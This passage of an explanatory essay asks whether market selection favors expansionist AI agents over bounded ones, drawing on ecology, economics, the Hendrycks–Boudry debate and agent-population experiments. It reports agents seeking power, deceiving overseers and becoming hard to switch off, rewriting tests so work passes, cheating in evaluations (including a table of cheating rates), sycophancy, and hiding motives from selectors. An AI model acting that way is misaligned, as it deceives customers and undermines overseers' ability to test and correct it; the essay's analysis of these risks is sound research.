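- b is the amount one expansionist takes from the bounded type, compared with what one more bounded agent would take.

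Suppose the market could support 1,000 expansionists or 400 bounded agents, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. The numbers of expansionists (E) and bounded agents (B) both stop changing when E + 0.5B = 1,000 and B + 0.3E = 400, which gives about 941 expansionists and 118 bounded agents.

Ecologists test whether such a balance is stable by checking whether each type can grow when it is rare, as *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* explains. Suppose there are a few bounded agents among 1,000 expansionists. If b is 0.3, the expansionists take as much from them as 300 bounded agents would. The bounded type's capacity is 400, so there is room for about 100 and the type grows. If b is 0.6, the expansionists take as much as 600 bounded agents would, which exceeds that capacity, so the bounded type dies out. In general, the bounded type can recover only if b is below K_B/K_E, which is 0.4 here. The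 expansionists can recover if a is below K_E/K_B, or 2.5.

If both numbers exceed their limits, whichever type gets established first keeps the other out. This might happen if the agents already in a market have signed its customers to exclusive contracts.

The outcome depends on overlap and capacity, not on the growth rates r_E and r_B, which appear in neither condition. Doubling r_B makes a rare bounded type recover twice as fast when b is 0.3 and decline twice as fast when b is 0.6. If the two types compete completely (a and b both equal 1), the type with the larger capacity wins even if it grows more slowly at first. Hardin's depositors differ in the growth they actually achieve, whereas r measures growth before crowding begins.

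The growth advantage *s* was fixed in the odds formula, but here it changes with the populations. If r_B is 20% a year and b is 0.3, a few bounded agents among 1,000 expansionists grow at 5% a year while the expansionists don't grow. The bounded agents' advantage falls to zero when their population reaches 118, and the expansionists still hold 89% of resources at that point. This kind of coexistence is compatible with step 5 of the selection argument, in which expansionists come to hold most resources.

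### When expansionists raise their own capacity

The equations treat capacities as fixed, but an expansionist can raise its own by building data centers, buying power plants and entering new markets. If the expansionists' capacity rises from 1,000 to 2,000 while the bounded type's stays at 400, the limit on b falls from 0.4 to 0.2. With b = 0.3, the balance that was stable now ends in exclusion, as it would at any expansionist capacity above 1,333.

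| Expansionist capacity | b | Limit on b | Expansionists in the end | Bounded agents in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 941 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1,946 | 108 |

In the last row, the expansionists have doubled their capacity by moving into markets that bounded agents don't use. The average expansionist then takes only half as much from the bounded type, so the bounded type survives at nearly its old size. An expansionist that opens a mine in the desert therefore threatens the warehouse-stocking agent less than one that buys up warehouses, even if both grow equally fast.

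### Stabilizing coexistence and slowing exclusion

In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), the ecologist Peter Chesson divides the causes of coexistence into two classes. Stabilizing mechanisms make members of a type compete more with one another than with other types, so a type that becomes rare has an advantage and recovers. Equalizing mechanisms reduce the average difference in fitness between types, where fitness means how well a type is suited to its environment overall.

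Equalizing by itself only delays the expansionists' rise to a majority. Suppose a subsidy to bounded agents cuts the expansionists' growth advantage from 20% a year to 2%. The expansionists would take ten times as long to become a majority, but they would still become one. Making the two types exactly equal would stop the trend, but chance could still eliminate either type because neither would tend to recover from losses. *Different but equal* argues that such perfect equality among species is highly improbable and fragile.

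Equalizing fitness helps more when something else stabilizes coexistence. Chesson's *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and shows that two species coexist if neither one's fitness exceeds the other's by a factor of more than 1 divided by the overlap. In the example with 941 expansionists and 118 bounded agents, the overlap is the square root of 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.39, so the two can coexist at fitness ratios up to 2.6. The expansionists' ratio is 1.9, which is within that limit, but doubling their capacity raises it to 3.9, which is above it.

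*Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* reports a similar limit in a laboratory experiment. Two species used different parts of the underwater light spectrum, which may have stabilized their coexistence when they competed equally well for phosphorus. But this difference couldn't make up for a much larger gap in their ability to compete for nitrogen.

Whether bounded and expansionist agents can coexist may depend on whether a type does better when it is common or when it is rare. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents may collaborate better with others of their own type, which would help whichever type is already common and make coexistence harder. The paper also suggests that a different type might do better against the common one, because customers prefer it or because it has learned to exploit the common type's habits. If that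 advantage shrinks as the different type becomes more common, both can last.

### Where a bounded AI service might find a niche

Competition itself can push agents into different niches. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) ran groups of initially identical learning programs on six sets of real data, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and city traffic. Conditions kept switching, for example between rising and falling markets, and only the best performer in each round learned from its result. The programs split into specialists. On a scale where 1 means complete specialization, they averaged 0.75 when they received a bonus for working in their preferred conditions. Without the bonus, they still scored above 0.30, compared with about 0.13 for a random baseline. Li also shows that if only one kind of condition ever occurs, every program specializes in the same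 thing. But the programs couldn't grow or go bankrupt, so the experiment doesn't test whether a small specialist can hold its niche against an expanding rival.

For AI services, the varied conditions are mostly differences in what customers want. A hospital may want an agent that explains every step, while an advertising firm may want the cheapest one. Services can also divide a market by place or time. *Toward a Theory of Coexistence in Shared Social-Ecological Systems* applies ecological theory to people who share the salmon fisheries of Cook Inlet, Alaska, and says direct competitors often coexist this way. An agent that does overnight bookkeeping on idle computers hardly competes for hardware with one that answers customers during the day.

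Rules can create niches too. If a company may not audit its own accounts, someone else must audit them, however capable the company's agents are. A rule that reserves enough work for 100 bounded agents stabilizes coexistence, because bounded agents can then recover if their numbers fall, whatever the expansionists' capacity.

Some contests have no overall winner. Suppose raiders seize resources from undefended agents but waste their weapons on defended ones. When raiders are common, defended agents do best. Once raiders become rare, undefended agents outgrow defended ones because they put no resources into defense, and then raiding becomes profitable again. As in rock-paper-scissors, each type loses to one of the others, so all three can persist in a cycle. But a large swing may wipe out one type, and if the defended agents disappear, nothing is left to stop the raiders.

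### Comparative advantage

Even an expansionist that is better at everything may gain by leaving some work to others. Suppose an hour of computing lets the expansionist do 100 translations or 50 contract reviews, and lets a bounded agent do 10 translations or 20 reviews. For each review it does, the expansionist gives up two translations, while the bounded agent gives up only half of one. If the two services trade one for one, the expansionist can spend an hour translating and exchange the work for 100 reviews, twice as many as it could do itself in that time.

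Economists call this comparative advantage. It guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but the bounded agent also has to pay for its computing. In an hour of computing, the bounded agent produces reviews worth 20 translations, while the expansionist could produce 100 translations. If both rent computers in the same market, the expansionist can therefore outbid the bounded agent. If the bounded agent owns its hardware, it earns more by renting the hardware out than by working, so it keeps its wealth but stops reviewing.

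Comparative advantage protects an agent's job best when a rival can't use the agent's resources for something else. A rival can usually repurpose a server, unlike a human worker's brain. A bounded agent is therefore safer if its computer suits only one kind of task, or if the expansionist agent has more computing power than it can profitably use.

### Which niches an expansionist could copy

A niche that depends only on skill is easy to enter. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that companies can adapt commercial models with their own data, and can download and modify "open weight" ones. If a bounded legal agent has customers only because it is well trained, an expansionist can train a similar agent and offer it alongside its other products. This raises b in the competition equations, and coexistence ends once b passes its limit. The strategy-stealing argument implies that the expansionist can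 enter the niche without changing its goal.

Private records, licenses and long relationships with customers are harder to copy, although an expansionist agent may be able to buy the firm that has them.

Niches that require an agent to be bounded offer more protection. A manufacturer, for example, might want a purchasing agent that will never use what it learns to become a competitor. An expansionist could promise this too, but it would have to forgo some growth to keep the promise. It could also break the promise in secret, so the niche protects bounded agents only to the extent that customers can detect a breach. An expansionist firm could also run a truly bounded agent as a subsidiary and collect the profits, in which case the bounded agent would survive while the expansionist's share grew.

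### Small firms beside large ones

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) describes market dominance and competitive entry as largely unexplored in markets for AI agents. The best evidence therefore comes from ordinary firms, many of whose owners have bounded aims. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) used a survey of 1,214 Americans who were starting a business. Only 24% wanted it to be "as large as possible", while the rest preferred a size they could manage themselves or with a few key employees. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years. More than half gave reasons for starting a business such as flexible hours or being their own boss.

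The survey also allows a rough test of whether selection favored ambitious founders. Among the 162 businesses that had revenue both at the start and four years later, 28% had founders who originally wanted to grow as large as possible. That is four percentage points higher than the share among all founders, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. Modest ambition doesn't seem to have made businesses much less likely to survive over four years.

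A small-business owner can plan to grow and still have a bounded goal. The *10KSBV 2025 Policy Brief* (2025), from the advocacy group 10,000 Small Businesses Voices, reports a more recent survey in which 74% of small-business owners said they plan to grow. This seems to conflict with the earlier survey, but a plumber who plans to go from three employees to five and then stop would count toward the 74%. The Canadian business federation CFIB quotes an owner who limits the firm to 10 employees despite having enough demand to expand, partly because clients value personal relationships with the staff.

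Small firms cluster where such niches exist. Hurst and Pugsley found that two-thirds of US firms with fewer than 20 employees were in 40 of 294 industries, including plumbing, law, dentistry and restaurants. In the skilled crafts, firms of this size employed 48% of workers, compared with 20% in the whole economy. Many of these businesses have to be near their customers, which limits how much business a large, distant firm can take from them, but an online AI service doesn't have this protection.

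The growth of large firms can even create room for small ones, as it did in brewing. Big brewers competed for the center of the market with beers that tasted almost the same, which left space for craft brewers to offer more variety (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2002). The United States had fewer than 50 breweries in the early 1980s. By 1999, it had 417 microbreweries, 928 brewpubs and 38 regional specialty breweries, according to UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*. In the same article, researcher Anand Swaminathan warns that growth is "self-defeating" for a brewer whose success depends on its identity. The research also finds that firms caught between the mass market and a narrow niche are in danger.

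AI companies may leave fewer gaps in the market than brewers did. Large breweries save money by making huge amounts of one beer, while an AI company can adapt one model to many tastes at little extra cost. This would be less likely to win over customers who care who made the product, as many craft-beer drinkers do.

### Survival without influence

A type of agent can survive and still hold only a small share of resources. In 2007, firms with fewer than 20 employees made up 90% of US firms with paid staff but took in only about 15% of sales. Kwon and colleagues found that the smallest half of US corporations always accounted for very little economic activity. By 2018, the smallest 99% of corporations together held only 3% of corporate assets.

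A type of agent can also survive without doing enough for those who depend on it. In a simulation by Lo and Zhao, selection led AI systems to spend 20% of their actions helping people, but the human population needed 32% to keep growing once AI became abundant. As AI spread, the human population shrank. The AI systems then collapsed too, because they needed human repairs to recover from shared failures. The human population then recovered, and AI began to grow again.

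This dependence kept AI from eliminating people. When Lo and Zhao let the AI systems do some of their own repairs, the result depended on chance. In 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, the human population grew enough within ten generations to secure the help it needed. In one run where it did not, AI had fewer early failures and so spread faster. An expansionist that relies on a bounded agent's services might likewise have a reason to keep that agent alive until the expansionist learns to provide those services itself.

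Suppose a law reserves enough work for 100 bounded agents while the number of expansionists rises from 1,000 to 100,000. The bounded agents' share of resources falls from 9% to 0.1%, even though they haven't lost any customers. But the expansionists can now outspend them a thousand to one if they try to have the law repealed.

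## Do human customers and developers select for restraint?

Premise 4 of the selection argument assumes that customers don't prefer restraint strongly enough to matter. AI agents spread mainly because developers release them and customers pay for them. If developers and customers reliably chose agents that stop when they have enough, expansionist agents could lose share however well they reinvested. Researchers disagree about how much people decide which agents spread, and the evidence on what people choose is mixed.

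### Competition among companies and armies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. He illustrates this with a story in which nobody wants that result. As agents become cheaper and more capable, companies use them for emails, then advertising, and eventually decisions that executives make today. After months or years without a mistake, companies drop human checks to save money. They also give vaguer instructions. A company whose agent has written good ads from detailed briefs for a year finds it more efficient to ask for a whole marketing campaign, and it may give the agent a bank account and the power to hire and fire. In the story, companies and countries that hold back lose ground to their competitors.

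Customers also set limits on their agents. A careful company might say "never break the law", while a less responsible one might say "don't get caught breaking the law". Hendrycks expects agents with weaker limits to do better in general, because they have every option the others have and a few more. Rivals copy the successful agents, so deception and power-seeking spread. The agents can then persuade their overseers to grant them more freedom, or become so embedded in power grids and financial systems that nobody dares switch them off. Hendrycks thinks that if some developers build altruistic AI, other developers' less altruistic agents will outcompete it.

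Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behavior that spreads an AI's information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. He says an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. A bounded agent can therefore be selfish. The warehouse-stocking agent might replace a stock clerk and still stop expanding at $50 million. His argument is mostly about behavior and the firms that profit from it. It bears on open-ended goals mainly where instructions become vaguer, as when a company replaces "write this ad" with "keep raising sales".

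### Dogs, airlines and reactors

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He argues that selection applies to AI because AI meets Lewontin's three conditions of variation, heredity and differential propagation, but his prediction that AI will be selfish relies on how selection works in the wild, where no one directs it. Dog breeding also meets the three conditions, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness in many kinds of dog, because breeders selected for meekness and obedience and killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people.

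Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. People decided what to build and release after GPT-4, which didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Engineers can also foresee some effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch, and borrow features from unrelated products, whereas natural selection mostly accumulates small changes within a line of descent. An AI that designed its own successors would choose them deliberately too. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

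They also warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because its traits depend on what the people selecting it want. Breeders created fighting dogs, and an army could similarly select the deadliest AI weapons while keeping complete control over their reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition needn't make a technology more dangerous, citing aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer over the decades. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, expensive legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Regulation also helped make both industries safer.

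Airlines are an unusually favorable case, however, because passengers are on the plane and crashes are hard to hide. The buyer of a ruthless purchasing agent has less reason to care about the harm it does, because that harm falls on the buyer's suppliers and rivals. Like people who live near a nuclear reactor but buy their electricity elsewhere, they depend on regulators to protect them.

### Breeding for intelligence

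In their April 2026 warning about evolving AI, published in PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domestication and blind selection, but they think breeding offers much less protection than Boudry and Friederich suppose.

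According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's news release about the paper, farmers bred animals for traits that didn't weaken human control, such as milk yield. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which also makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that an organism doesn't need superior intelligence to be dangerous, since even the simple rabies virus manipulates its hosts. They want AI reproduction to remain under complete central control, partly because imperfect control favors systems that can evade it.

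Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and that the programs now far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he says the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

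Chess programs are weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may have a bank account and internet access. Greater ability is also a concern even if an agent has no desire to dominate, because it can make any unwanted habit harder to detect.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that developers aren't the only ones who select AI traits. In passages that Boudry quotes, they say that online platforms may select for engagement, attackers for the ability to do damage, and markets for fast release over safety. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. Later selection can bring back traits that the original developer removed.

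Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders also produced medieval crops and dog breeds. He thinks varied tastes make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If an AI causes harm because someone bred it to be addictive, he blames human aims, as with cigarettes. This is a good answer if customers' tastes differ. But customers who disagree about almost everything else may all pay more for an agent that earns more, and Hendrycks's argument requires only that shared preference.

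PNAS published a short version of Boudry's case in July 2026, together with a reply by Müller and colleagues. They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behavior, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. For example, an agent with a true rate of 3 serious failures per 10,000 tasks would still have a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without one. It would then fail seriously about 300 times in a million real tasks. Müller and colleagues add that controllability comes at the expense of usefulness, which gives developers a reason to accept less control.

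In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that judging AI by its outward traits has risks, but notes that breeders judged animals this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Unlike a dog, though, a capable AI may understand how people select it and hide whatever they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with selfish reasons to hide its motives must already be selfish, so this can't explain how selfishness evolved. That is a fair point about where selfishness comes from, but it is a weaker reply to the selection argument, which needs only a few expansionists to begin with, from any source.

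It is also not always clear who is selecting. One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify their own code and then take tests. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the tests. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say the distinction will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. They propose examining the whole system around a model, as well as the model itself, to determine whether it can evolve.

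Boudry and Friederich mention a case in between, which Darwin called unconscious selection. People who always keep their best animals can change a breed without meaning to. A company might do the same by running a thousand sales agents and automatically copying the most profitable hundred each month. It would be selecting for profit without choosing the traits that increase it. If lying to customers were one of those traits, it could spread through the agents before anyone noticed.

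### What customers reward

Tyler Cowen doubts that most people want ruthless AIs, and says he doesn't try to hire ruthless employees. He acknowledges that the answer depends on context, and wonders whether finance bots might be the exception. In Marginal Revolution, he asked for a formal model that includes people's choices.

Customers have good reasons to want agents that show restraint toward them. A company that pays for an agent's computing will notice if the agent keeps buying more after the job is done, and will probably switch to one that stops. But the same company may want its agent to be relentless in its dealings with everyone else.

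Suppose two companies' agents bargain over a deal worth $100,000. If both agents are restrained, each company gets $50,000. If only one is relentless, its company gets $70,000 and the other gets $30,000. If both are relentless, the haggling wastes $20,000 and each company gets $40,000. Each company does better with a relentless agent whatever the other chooses, although both get more when both agents are restrained than when both are relentless. The result changes if companies can recognize a relentless agent and refuse to deal with it, because its company then gets nothing and would do better with a restrained one. Cowen's preference for employees who aren't ruthless makes the most sense where people know one another's reputations.

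A relentless agent can still have a satiable goal. For example, an agent that will do anything to win one contract stops once it has won. Demand for relentless agents therefore selects for weak scruples more than for open-ended goals. Customers have a reason to ask for an agent with an open-ended goal mostly when their own goal is open-ended, as an investment fund's is.

Cowen also suggested that people could control AIs through contracts that reward good results. In economic theory, a contract that passes all the gains and losses on to a risk-neutral agent can make it work as hard as the customer would like. A cautious agent would do less, and people might stop investing in one that did no work. But a bonus motivates only an agent that wants more money. A satiable agent that had already earned enough would ignore it, so customers who relied on bonuses would favor agents with open-ended goals.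 Customers who can tell an agent what to do don't have this problem.

Events in 2025 supported Cowen's prediction that people would favor AIs that please them. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that users in a trial seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers thought it behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI believed that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release. In August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

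*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this preference with 1,604 people. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

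Boudry counts this eagerness to please as a sign of domestication, and OpenAI's quick reversal fits his view that developers select against bad traits once they see them. But the users in the trial had approved of the trait, so human selection favored answers that felt good over answers that were good for them. This didn't make the model expansionist, but a flattering agent could still help its owner grow because customers return to it.

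The history of AI design also offers some evidence that people choose performance over oversight when the two conflict. Boudry and Friederich cite Hendrycks's point that the field moved from symbolic programs, which people could follow relatively easily, to deep learning systems, whose abilities are very hard to predict. Developers and customers accepted the loss of transparency because the new systems worked much better.

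### What buyers can observe

Hendrycks's claim that agents with weaker limits win depends on how often people catch their misconduct. Suppose a lie earns an agent's owner $10,000, and getting caught costs $100,000 in fines and lost business. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, lying gains the owner $5,000 on average, so agents willing to lie have an advantage. At 20%, lying loses $10,000 on average, so honest agents have the advantage. At 10%, the owner breaks even on average. In aviation, a crash is almost impossible to hide and can bankrupt an airline, so selection strongly favors safety.

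Customers are good at rejecting products whose faults they experience themselves. Hendrycks describes how people abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer as it became known for errors, slowness and poor security. But he notes that a product can spread merely by appearing useful. A customer who asks an agent to fix a program may see that all the tests now pass, without seeing that the agent rewrote the tests.

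Published test scores have the same weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have an ability it lacks. Unless the graders notice, cheating raises the score that buyers use to compare models. This is a problem for Boudry's claim that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its future propagation, because a better score can win customers and developers often build their next model on a successful one.

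In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a public record of its own safety tests, the security startup Gray Swan reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rates among models on sale varied enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
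| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low cheating rates support Boudry and Friederich. As GPT-6.2 Astra shows, a developer can make one of the most capable models available and still have it cheat rarely, at least in these tests. But the high rates suggest that customers don't reliably eliminate cheating. Google sells a model that cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs, even though it also sells one that cheated in only 8.0%.

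Customers may not have known about the difference, or they may have cared more about price and speed. The tracker lets them compare models, so whether they now move away from the worst cheaters will be a better test of their preferences. The figures also can't show a trend. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is pushing companies toward better alignment, with models scoring better on alignment tests over time. Cheating also isn't the same as expansion, since an agent may cheat to finish a small task and then stop. Gray Swan's tests do show that models with an undesirable trait can remain on sale in a market where people make the decisions.

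Even a low rate of cheating matters when an agent works unsupervised. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% applied independently to each of 100 tasks, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Rates in ordinary work may be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) comes close to the model Cowen asked for. In the model, firms buy machines that run on AI software. The software divides each machine's output between goods for people and new machines with the same software. In an efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement. Sometimes a small error creates software that makes slightly more machines and slightly fewer goods. This software behaves in an expansionist way, although it has no goal in the model, only a number that sets how much of its output becomes new machines.

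If buyers can see exactly what the software does, machines that favor their own reproduction sell for less, so firms have less reason to use them and they eventually disappear. But if buyers see only an imperfect signal of each machine's performance, a small enough error toward favoring reproduction always spreads, however accurate the signal is. This is because, as the error gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the reproductive advantage.

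A simplified example shows why. Let d be the extra fraction of machines that the faulty software makes, and suppose that prices reduce its growth by 10 × d². If d is 20%, the penalty is 40% and the software dies out. If d is 1%, the penalty is only 0.1% and it spreads. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger stops the 1% error, but an error of 0.05% still spreads because its penalty is only 0.025%. Further errors can then build on that one. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume.

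The economy can take a very long time to get where the proof shows it is heading. In the example with the stronger penalty, the faulty software grows only 0.025% faster per generation than everything else. By the odds formula, it would need about 18,000 generations to go from 1% of machines to half. Better monitoring would therefore greatly delay the spread of faulty software, even though it couldn't make the efficient economy stable.

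The model also assumes that each machine passes its own software to the machines it builds. Developers today usually copy an AI model from a master version and can check that every copy is identical, so an error in one customer's copy doesn't spread to others. The danger is greater when AI systems help train their successors, which Ely and Szentes give as a present-day example of machines producing machines. A slight bias in one generation can then pass to the next without any copying error.

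## What happens when populations of AI agents are put under selection?

Ely and Szentes proved their result about hypothetical machines. Researchers have also begun to put real language models under selection by copying the agents that do well in a simulated market and removing those that fail. Most of these experiments measure accuracy, honesty or cooperation rather than growth.

### Paying for one trait and getting another

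Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which reworded copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced the prompts of bankrupt agents. The twenty arithmetic agents were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their first prompts were reworded versions of the same two sentences. The researchers ran each version of the market ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

In two versions of the market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In the first, it then lost 500 units if the answer was wrong. In the second, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. A third, neutral version had no money, and in each round two agents chosen at random were replaced by new ones using reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts.

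| Market | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end (average of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

In the neutral version, prompts varied and passed to new agents, but success made no difference. Accuracy still rose to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, or a model asked to reword a prompt may tend to add instructions to work carefully. Rewording alone might therefore explain about half of the improvement in the market with fines. It can't explain why accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, since rewording, if anything, raised accuracy.

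That market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Accuracy fell because the model gets these problems right mainly when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. By the last rounds, surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator." Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for traits that change together because they share a cause.

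The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the size of the effect. If copies are exact, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and the number of copies each agent leaves, divided by the average number of copies. Suppose half the agents are wordy and 90% accurate, and half are terse and 10% accurate, so average accuracy is 50%. If each terse agent leaves 1.5 copies and each wordy agent leaves 0.5, the covariance is −0.2 and the average number of copies is 1. Average accuracy therefore falls by 20 percentage points to 30%, even though only brevity affected how many copies each agent left.

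*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the same equation on small language models during training. The researchers rewarded a model for the quality of its actions and constructed a second trait that was correlated with quality but didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Useful traits can spread this way too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that training a model on scenarios that reward beneficial traits also improved its behavior in areas the training didn't cover.

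An open-ended goal, or a satiable one, could therefore spread without helping an agent compete, if the agents that had it also happened to be cheap or accurate. An agent that stops when a job is good enough uses less computing, which real customers pay for, much as the agents in the token market did. But an agent that uses little computing on each job may still take on as many jobs as it can get.

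### How one founder took over

In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final round descended from the same one of the twenty founders. The payment rule may explain this. An agent that earns 100 units for an answer and pays one unit per token breaks even at 100 tokens, but the typical founder used about 309, so it lost roughly 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. A founder whose prompt happened to produce very short answers could survive. New agents copied only the five most profitable survivors, and soon most of those were that founder's descendants.

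Rapid turnover alone doesn't produce this result. The neutral market replaced agents just as fast, at two per round, and an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants at the end. In the market with fines, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. More lines survived there, probably because several founders' prompts led to careful enough work.

When one founder's descendants take over a population, all the traits they inherited from it spread too, whether or not those traits helped. If the founder's prompt had contained an instruction to keep growing, or to stop at some limit, that instruction could have spread through the whole population by luck. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had no such instructions, and if they had, rewording would sometimes have removed them.

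The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never traded or communicated. A customer who checked the arithmetic would also have abandoned the silent calculators. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that customers in some real markets can't or don't check the work.

### Copying successful neighbors

Selection can also act through imitation, as when people switch to an assistant that worked well for a friend. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who switched assistants this way over 2,000 generations. Each assistant was based on one of three small commercial models and had either a "collective" instruction (such as to be altruistic) or a "selfish" one (such as to be opportunistic). The models first wrote strategies for each instruction and translated them into code, so the simulation could run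 thousands of games without querying the models again.

In one of the three games, every player has one unit in each of 20 rounds and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share, including those who put nothing in. If all four players in a group contribute, each ends the round with 2 units. If one keeps its unit, it ends with 2.5 and the others with 1.5. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only about 3% of the unit it gave up, so the temptation to keep it is much stronger.

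After playing four games, each user compares scores with one other user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and instruction. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of copying is:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(own score − other user's score))

Two users with equal scores copy each other half the time. Suppose selfish users score 0.1 more than collective ones. A collective user who meets a selfish one then switches with probability 52.5%, and the selfish user with probability 47.5%. The difference acts like a growth advantage of 5% per generation, so by the odds formula selfish users would go from 1% to half of the population in about 92 generations. Small random changes to models and instructions keep any type from disappearing permanently.

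The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total score on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%). In the collective risk game, players avoid a disaster only if at least half contribute. In the common pool game, they harvest a resource that needs time to regrow.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
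|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups preserve some cooperation because a few of them consist entirely of collective users, who then score very well and attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, the chance that a collective user's groupmates are all collective too is one in eight in a group of 4 and practically zero in a group of 64.

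Selection in this experiment favored whatever scored well, and the instruction only roughly predicted the score. When the researchers made users more sensitive to score differences, the share of users choosing collective instructions in small common pool groups fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Most users had switched to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with a selfish instruction, and its strategies harvested sustainably in small groups despite that instruction. In groups of 64, selfish instructions dominated at every sensitivity the researchers tried.

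The players were anonymous and couldn't communicate, which made cooperation difficult. In an older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played a game in which one agent gives units to another, who receives twice the amount. Donors could see how recipients had treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

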